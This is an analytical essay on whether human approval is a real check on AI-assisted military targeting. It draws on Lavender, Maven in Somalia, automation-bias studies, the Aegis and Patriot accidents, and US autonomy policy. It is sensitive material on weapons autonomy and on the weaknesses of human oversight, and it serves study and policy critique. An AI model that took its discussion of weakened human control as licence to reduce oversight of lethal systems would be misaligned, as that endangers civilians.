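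That check could catch only one kind of mistake. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who happened to share a militant's name. Most of them would have been men too, so the check would have missed them. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake, though the public evidence doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

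Lack of time may not have been the main reason the checks were so short. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and an officer with nothing else to do in an eight-hour shift could have spent eight minutes on each. He probably had other duties, but according to this account, commanders had already decided that the system's output was good enough. In terms of an approval matrix, they had lowered the evidence requirement for a whole type of target, which left the approving officer little to decide.

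The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions. The two accounts conflict over whether that examination took place. The claim of 20 seconds is based on anonymous testimony, and the army has published no records of how long its analysts took.

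### The Somalia study

Little evidence exists about what happens to civilians after a force adopts such software. Shabibi looked for some in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, according to Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. His Airwars study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results.

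| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

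The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily have arisen by chance, even if the true risk per strike had stayed the same, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

The headline of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version published by Airwars' partner The Intercept, gets the order of events right but doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. Bot Mutiny reports that the article itself names several other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.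 Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm per strike without any AI.

The study also can't separate strikes that used Maven from the rest, because that information is classified. If only a few of the 153 strikes used it, even a large effect would barely change the total. The counts depend on local reporting, which may improve or worsen over time. Local and official counts also differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while American forces have confirmed five.

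A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and districts, under the same rules. The military could do this from its own records. The data so far fit the view that AI led to more deaths by helping the force find more targets, but they fit equally well the view that looser rules had the same effect. Shabibi's more cautious finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the study could not have detected a modest reduction.

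According to Manson's book, as Bot Mutiny relays it, the software's first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when other evidence counts against it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people wrong advice and seeing how many follow it.

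*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested people on a task close to a targeting decision. Across two experiments, more than 500 participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which it showed and whether to fire. A robot or an on-screen agent then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answers. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it, which is no better than chance.

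The participants were not trained officers, and they saw each image so briefly that deferring to a machine was not unreasonable. An approver who can replay the video has much better grounds for disagreeing with the machine. The experiment is therefore most relevant to checks in which people have little evidence of their own.

Medical studies test trained professionals on comparable tasks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when it was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

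Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent, and the other group scored about 85 per cent. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, so training had not removed the problem.

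For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to rely on it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course on AI might therefore lead some approvers to trust it too much.

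These experiments don't show how often officers approve bad strikes, or that a force is better off without software. If an officer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time and the software is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts everything it proposes will make fewer mistakes than before. But he will have stopped checking, so the software's errors will become strikes. A force can therefore become more accurate on average while losing human control over individual strikes.

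The strongest reason to expect better software to improve judgment is that it can point people to what they would otherwise miss. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a warning gives the approver more reason to look again than a finished proposal that includes a weapon, which mostly encourages agreement. Under the revised American doctrine, the military should also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

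### How to tell whether an approval is a real check

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. A force could test whether the people who approve its strikes have each of these.

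An approver who sees only a label, a confidence score and a proposed bomb has no good basis for disagreeing. To judge the strike, the approver needs the video, the date of the images, the origin of each report and the weapons that the software ranked lower. Investigators need the same material afterwards. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs from statistical AI, and that people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. He urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit the system's decisions.

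The average time an officer spends on each case matters less than how much that time varies between cases. An officer who takes 20 seconds over a launcher in an empty desert and six minutes over one beside a clinic is probably responding to the difference, but probably isn't if he takes 20 seconds over both.

If approvers never refuse a proposed strike, either the proposals are nearly perfect or the approval is not a real check. A moderate refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because officers may refuse good proposals and accept bad ones. It helps to know why they refused and whether they refuse more often when the evidence is weaker. Officers must also be able to refuse without damaging their careers.

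The most direct test is to plant false proposals among the real ones and count how many the approvers catch. A safeguard would withdraw each false target before anyone could fire. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags.

Suppose two operations centres each receive 1,000 real proposals a month, of which 30 are wrong, and each refuses 30. Testers then plant 40 false proposals in each centre. One catches 36 and the other eight. If each centre catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the first approves about three bad strikes a month and the second about 24, although their refusal rates on real proposals are identical. The second centre would also be refusing about 24 sound proposals a month.

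The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An officer who can spot a lorry that the software has labelled as a launcher may still not notice that a building listed as a barracks has become a school. The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people are more likely to miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. As targeting software improves and its mistakes become rarer, approvers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

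## When a machine applies the guidance itself

Suppose a force strikes launchers using the same invented matrix, sensors, weapons and no-strike list as before, but replaces the operations-centre director with software. The software orders a strike whenever two independent sources agree, the vehicle is clear of protected sites and estimated civilian deaths are five or fewer. To isolate the effect of the guidance, assume the software checks these conditions as accurately as a person would.

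If the strikes go as well as before, the people who wrote the matrix had already done the important thinking, but if they go much worse, the director was supplying judgment that the matrix didn't contain.

There are good reasons to expect little difference when a machine applies the guidance instead of a person. In the ordinary launcher case, the director mostly applies conditions that others have set, and an approver who never refuses a strike contributes even less. Software isn't affected by fatigue or a desire for revenge. A commander who wants every working launcher destroyed may come closer to that with a program that follows her criteria than with an exhausted officer who has ideas of his own.

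But people sometimes hold back when no rule tells them to. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six walked round his sniper team's position with some goats, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The team later realized she had been reporting on them by radio. Scharre argues that scouting for the enemy made her a lawful target, because the law of war sets no minimum age for taking part in fighting. Nobody in the team suggested shooting her, but software that attacked everyone who met the legal test would have attacked her.

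People who receive orders routinely supply limits of this kind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show some children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of dice and ruled them out when making the request. The person presumably hadn't, but any sensible adult would have known to choose another game.

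This makes the experiment a slightly unfair test of machines, since the matrix was written for people with common sense. Someone writing it for software would write down much more. The closest real cases of guidance written for a machine come from air and missile defence.

### Aegis: conditions set on board

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its missiles. According to Scharre, crews prepare conditions called doctrine statements, which describe a threat by features such as speed, altitude, heading and identification signals. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system fires at whatever meets the conditions unless someone stops it. Other settings leave the decision to fire with a person, and a separate switch blocks all launches.

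A hypothetical statement might cover anything within 30 kilometres that flies towards the ship below 50 metres, faster than 900 kilometres an hour and without a friendly signal. Almost nothing except an anti-ship missile fits that description. The officers who activate the statement are aboard while it is in force. They can see whether fishing boats or friendly helicopters are nearby, and they can turn the automatic setting off within seconds. They decide before any particular missile appears, but perhaps only minutes before.

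The worst accident involving an Aegis ship happened when the crew, not the system, decided whether to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them as an attacker might. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack.

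The airliner would not have been fired on under a doctrine statement that required the aircraft to be descending, but it might have been under one that required only an approaching aircraft without a friendly military signal. The case is good evidence that the people who make the final decision can add mistakes of their own, but it doesn't show that automatic fire would have been safer.

### Patriot in 2003

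Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the first accident in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew, whose training had stressed quick reactions and trust in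 the system, had about a minute to decide and fired. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The second accident came even closer to the thought experiment. In Scharre's account, Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told a battery to make its launchers ready, apparently meaning only that it should prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready, without anyone having decided to attack the F/A-18.

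The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in its *Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the main system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that batteries had too little information about what other units could see. It also criticized Patriot's operating philosophy, under which the system was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust it. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, but in Iraq the board counted nine enemy ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With that many sorties, a mistake on one in 20,000 would be enough to produce two shootdowns. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

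John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, spent decades working on Patriot for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames the failure of supervision on designers who automated functions without working out what people would then have to do, and on training that consisted largely of routine drills. Testers had already seen the system misclassify aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. One general described the operators' job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

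If he is right, the thought experiment has sometimes happened unplanned. A crew member was present when the battery fired at the Tornado, but he had little information except what the system gave him and little reason to doubt it. Removing him might have changed nothing, but that has more to do with the crew's training and equipment than with what a person could have contributed. Someone with a minute to decide, a working data link and a warning about false classifications might well have held fire.

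The missile category was a failure of advance judgment because its criteria were too loose. It also shows why putting loose criteria into software is dangerous. Every battery running the same program will make the same mistake about the same flight path, whereas different crews reading a vague printed order may reach different answers.

### Why air defence is easier to specify

Despite these accidents, air defence is probably one of the most favourable settings for automatic engagement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that has protected ships since 1980 and handles every step from searching for a threat to checking whether it hit, without operator input during the engagement. He notes that forces have mainly used such systems against missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are mostly absent.

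An incoming missile is military by nature, with no crew who might surrender and no civilian cargo. Radar directly measures its speed and path, which distinguish it from nearly everything else in the sky. Friendly aircraft can carry equipment that identifies them. The people defending a ship also know that if they do nothing, the missile will reach them in less than a minute.

On land, an enemy lorry moves at the same speed as any other lorry, civilians don't carry equipment that answers a military radar, and a sensor has to infer what the lorry is carrying. If the force waits, the lorry may drive to a depot where someone can look at it again. A force that replaces its last human approver with a machine therefore loses more in a town than at sea, and often gains less. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, so success in air defence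 will be a poor guide to how the newer systems perform.

### Writing guidance for a machine

Area and time are the easiest limits to write. A commander can give a weapon the corners of a box and a time at which it must stop. If the weapon navigates by satellite, the enemy may jam the signal, so she also has to specify what the weapon does when it can no longer determine its position.

A signature is a set of measurable features that mark a type of target, such as a vehicle's shape, heat or radio emissions. A good signature identifies a launcher or an air-defence radar fairly reliably, but it may also match an inflatable decoy or an armoured ambulance that shares its chassis with a troop carrier. Commanders can set exclusions for known look-alikes, for instance by forbidding attacks on anything that shows a red cross or lies within a set distance of a listed hospital. But software can apply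 these exclusions only to what its sensors detect or its list includes, so it may miss a red cross covered in mud or a clinic that opened yesterday.

Hostile intent is harder to define in a rule. As with the armed man at the checkpoint, a rule about distance or movement only substitutes a measurement for a judgment about the person's purpose.

Surrender raises the same difficulty, and the person surrendering must also find a way to communicate with the weapon. In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking him. Its operators understood that he was giving up and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. Software could learn to recognize raised hands, but these operators interpreted an improvised plea and worked out a way to accept it.

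On proportionality, software can compare an estimate of civilian deaths with a number, but somebody has to decide the military value of destroying a launcher. If the commander fixes that value beforehand, she is again relying on a casualty ceiling, which doesn't take into account whether this particular launcher still matters. If the software calculates the value, it needs information about the ceasefire talks, the land commander's plans and anything else that could change the answer.

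Software may still be able to do these things. Instead of writing a rule for every case, developers can train a model on examples of human decisions, or give a language model the commander's intent in ordinary words and have it flag cases that seem not to fit. Such a system might have held fire when the girl walked past with her goats. But it is hard to find out beforehand whether a system will make these decisions well. Testers can count how often software correctly identifies a launcher, because each vehicle either is one or isn't. They have far fewer recorded surrenders to test with, and experienced officers may disagree about whether an attack would be proportionate. The enemy also has good reason to stage scenes that the developers never saw.

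### Advance control directives

Several researchers think better preparation can make up for some of what is lost. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. She has in mind systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defences, and systems too slow to hold a person's attention, such as an underwater vehicle that crosses an empty ocean for weeks. Swarms raise a similar problem because too many machines act at once.

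Devitt proposes doing the thinking before deployment, at a pace that suits people. Those with the authority to approve the system's actions would work with it in training, exercises and simulations. They could slow down a fast engagement to examine each choice, or speed up a long patrol so that the important moments came close together. The directive would then record explicitly what the system may do, and lawyers could compare the system's behaviour with that record after an incident. She does not set out specific legal limits, and she leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

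This would improve on much existing guidance. A commander who had watched a simulated weapon make 200 decisions would understand her own criteria far better than one who had only approved a table. The simulation might have revealed that Patriot could mistake a diving aircraft for a missile. It would help much less with situations its designers had not thought of.

The medical comparison also has limits, because a patient makes choices about her own body, while a commander authorizes harm to other people who have not consented. Doctors and relatives also normally interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, and even they may learn less from it than the patient hopes. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, tested this with 401 older patients and the people they had chosen to decide for them. Decision-makers who read or discussed the patient's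 written directive predicted what treatment the patient would want no better than those who had not seen one. If a spouse gains so little from such a document, a commander should be cautious about how much of her intent a written directive can convey to software.

### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the standard of meaningful human control, which they think assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They expect the human role to move from control towards command as robots become more capable and each person directs more of them.

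Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A leader explains an operation's purpose, sets the acceptable risk, describes the result she wants, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Australian doctrine, their main example, lists the elements of command as responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. A leader can have all of these without directing each action.

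Officers do already lead people this way, but mission command works because a subordinate who understands the purpose can depart from the plan when the facts change. A lieutenant ordered to seize a bridge so that supplies can cross will look for another crossing if the bridge has collapsed. Mission command therefore relies heavily on judgment at the time of the strike. A machine could take the lieutenant's place only if it understood the commander's purpose well enough to know when to stop, and the thought experiment casts doubt on that ability. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in part.

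Command also determines who must answer for a strike, but a commander can accept full responsibility for a weapon and still be unable to stop it if a bus arrives.

### When somebody has to verify the target

Sari starts from the duty in Article 57 to verify targets. Like Ekelhof, he treats target selection as a process with several stages, so he argues that even an autonomous weapon does only part of the selecting. People choose the category and define the profile, and the weapon searches for objects that match. Its sensors and computers are also much more limited than those of a headquarters, so he expects it to take over only some tasks near the end of the process.

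He divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and singling out the particular object for attack. For the launcher, a commander can settle most of the legal element in advance, since launchers are military objectives by nature. She cannot carry out the other three for a vehicle that nobody has detected.

Sari concludes from this that nobody can complete the duty of verification when the weapon is activated, and that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the actual object. He disagrees with the Red Cross, which holds that users must make the whole assessment before they activate the weapon. The proportionality test applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the people who launched the weapon also cannot finish weighing the expected harm until the target has been verified.

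A force can respond to his argument either by keeping a person involved until the weapon has found its target or by accepting that the weapon carries out part of the verification. The second option makes compliance with the law depend on how well the software works in that place and on that day, though it doesn't make the weapon a legal decision-maker with duties of its own.

### An illustrative calculation

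A simple model shows how the value of the last person depends on the guidance. Let *N* be the number of cases in which the written conditions would permit a strike, and *a* the share of them that the authors foresaw. In foreseen cases a share *e1* of the strikes would be wrongful, and in unforeseen cases a larger share, *e2*. A person stops a share *r* of the wrongful strikes in unforeseen cases. Then:

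Wrongful strikes = *N*[*a*·*e1* + (1 − *a*)·*e2*·(1 − *r*)]

In an invented example of 500 cases, the error rate is 2 per cent in foreseen cases and 50 per cent in unforeseen ones, and a person stops 60 per cent of the errors in the unforeseen cases. If a machine that only applies the guidance replaced that person, *r*, the share of those errors that are stopped, would fall to zero.

| Share of cases foreseen | Wrongful strikes with a person | Wrongful strikes without one | Difference |
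|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 14.5 | 22 | 7.5 |
| 70 per cent | 37 | 82 | 45 |

The person is the same in both rows but prevents six times as many wrongful strikes when the guidance covers less. The first row might resemble missile defence at sea, and the second might resemble strikes in a town.

The model leaves out the errors that people add, as the crew of the Vincennes did. In the first row, the person's advantage disappears if he adds wrongful strikes in about 1.6 per cent of the 475 foreseen cases. In the second, he would have to add them in almost 13 per cent of 350. The machine could match the person in the first row by cutting its error rate in foreseen cases from 2 per cent to about 0.4. It could not match him in the second row even if it made no errors in foreseen cases, because the unforeseen ones alone would produce 75 wrongful strikes.

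The assumed value of *r* is also probably too high for a hurried approver, and automation bias could reduce it sharply. If the person stops only 10 per cent of the errors in unforeseen cases, the second row's total with a person rises from 37 to 74.5, and the person makes little difference.

A force might try to combine the advantages of both by having the machine handle familiar cases and refer strange ones to a person. If the machine recognizes half of the unforeseen cases, and the person still stops 60 per cent of the errors in those, the second row's total is about 60. But the software may treat the most dangerous cases as familiar, as Patriot did when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

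The formula also treats every wrongful strike as equally bad and leaves out good strikes that a person refuses or delays. It holds *N* constant, although a force that no longer waits for approvals may attack more often. With 1,000 cases, the machine in the first row would produce 44 wrongful strikes. No one knows *a* before a war starts, and an intelligent enemy will try to reduce it.

### American policy

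The United States does not require a person to approve each strike. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon may then operate by itself. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

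A force could therefore remove the director from the launcher case without breaking this policy, if it met the directive's other conditions. These include realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a set time and area, or else stop or get an operator's input. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't target people. This fits the view that air defence is the easier case.

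The same hardware might count as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on its settings and its user's orders. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure.

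In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision by early December, although it may have issued one without making it public.

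The memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgment the revised directive should require. It calls for faster adoption of AI, systems that respect the chain of command, and commanders who remain accountable. It also requires "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition could cover a person who cancels an attack in time, or one who changes the settings after a bad strike has already hit people.

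The Joint Chiefs revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV, a new chapter describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Joint Chiefs write that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. They acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include any.

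The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the new chapter, which describes a possible future rather than present practice. The reply is harder to reconcile with Phalanx, unless "AI" excludes older automated systems.

Other plans point towards greater autonomy. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Officials want it to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous weapons, since a person may fly them and choose their targets, but large numbers would make it harder to provide a person for each one.

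If AI is to initiate strikes under human monitoring, someone has to monitor it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.
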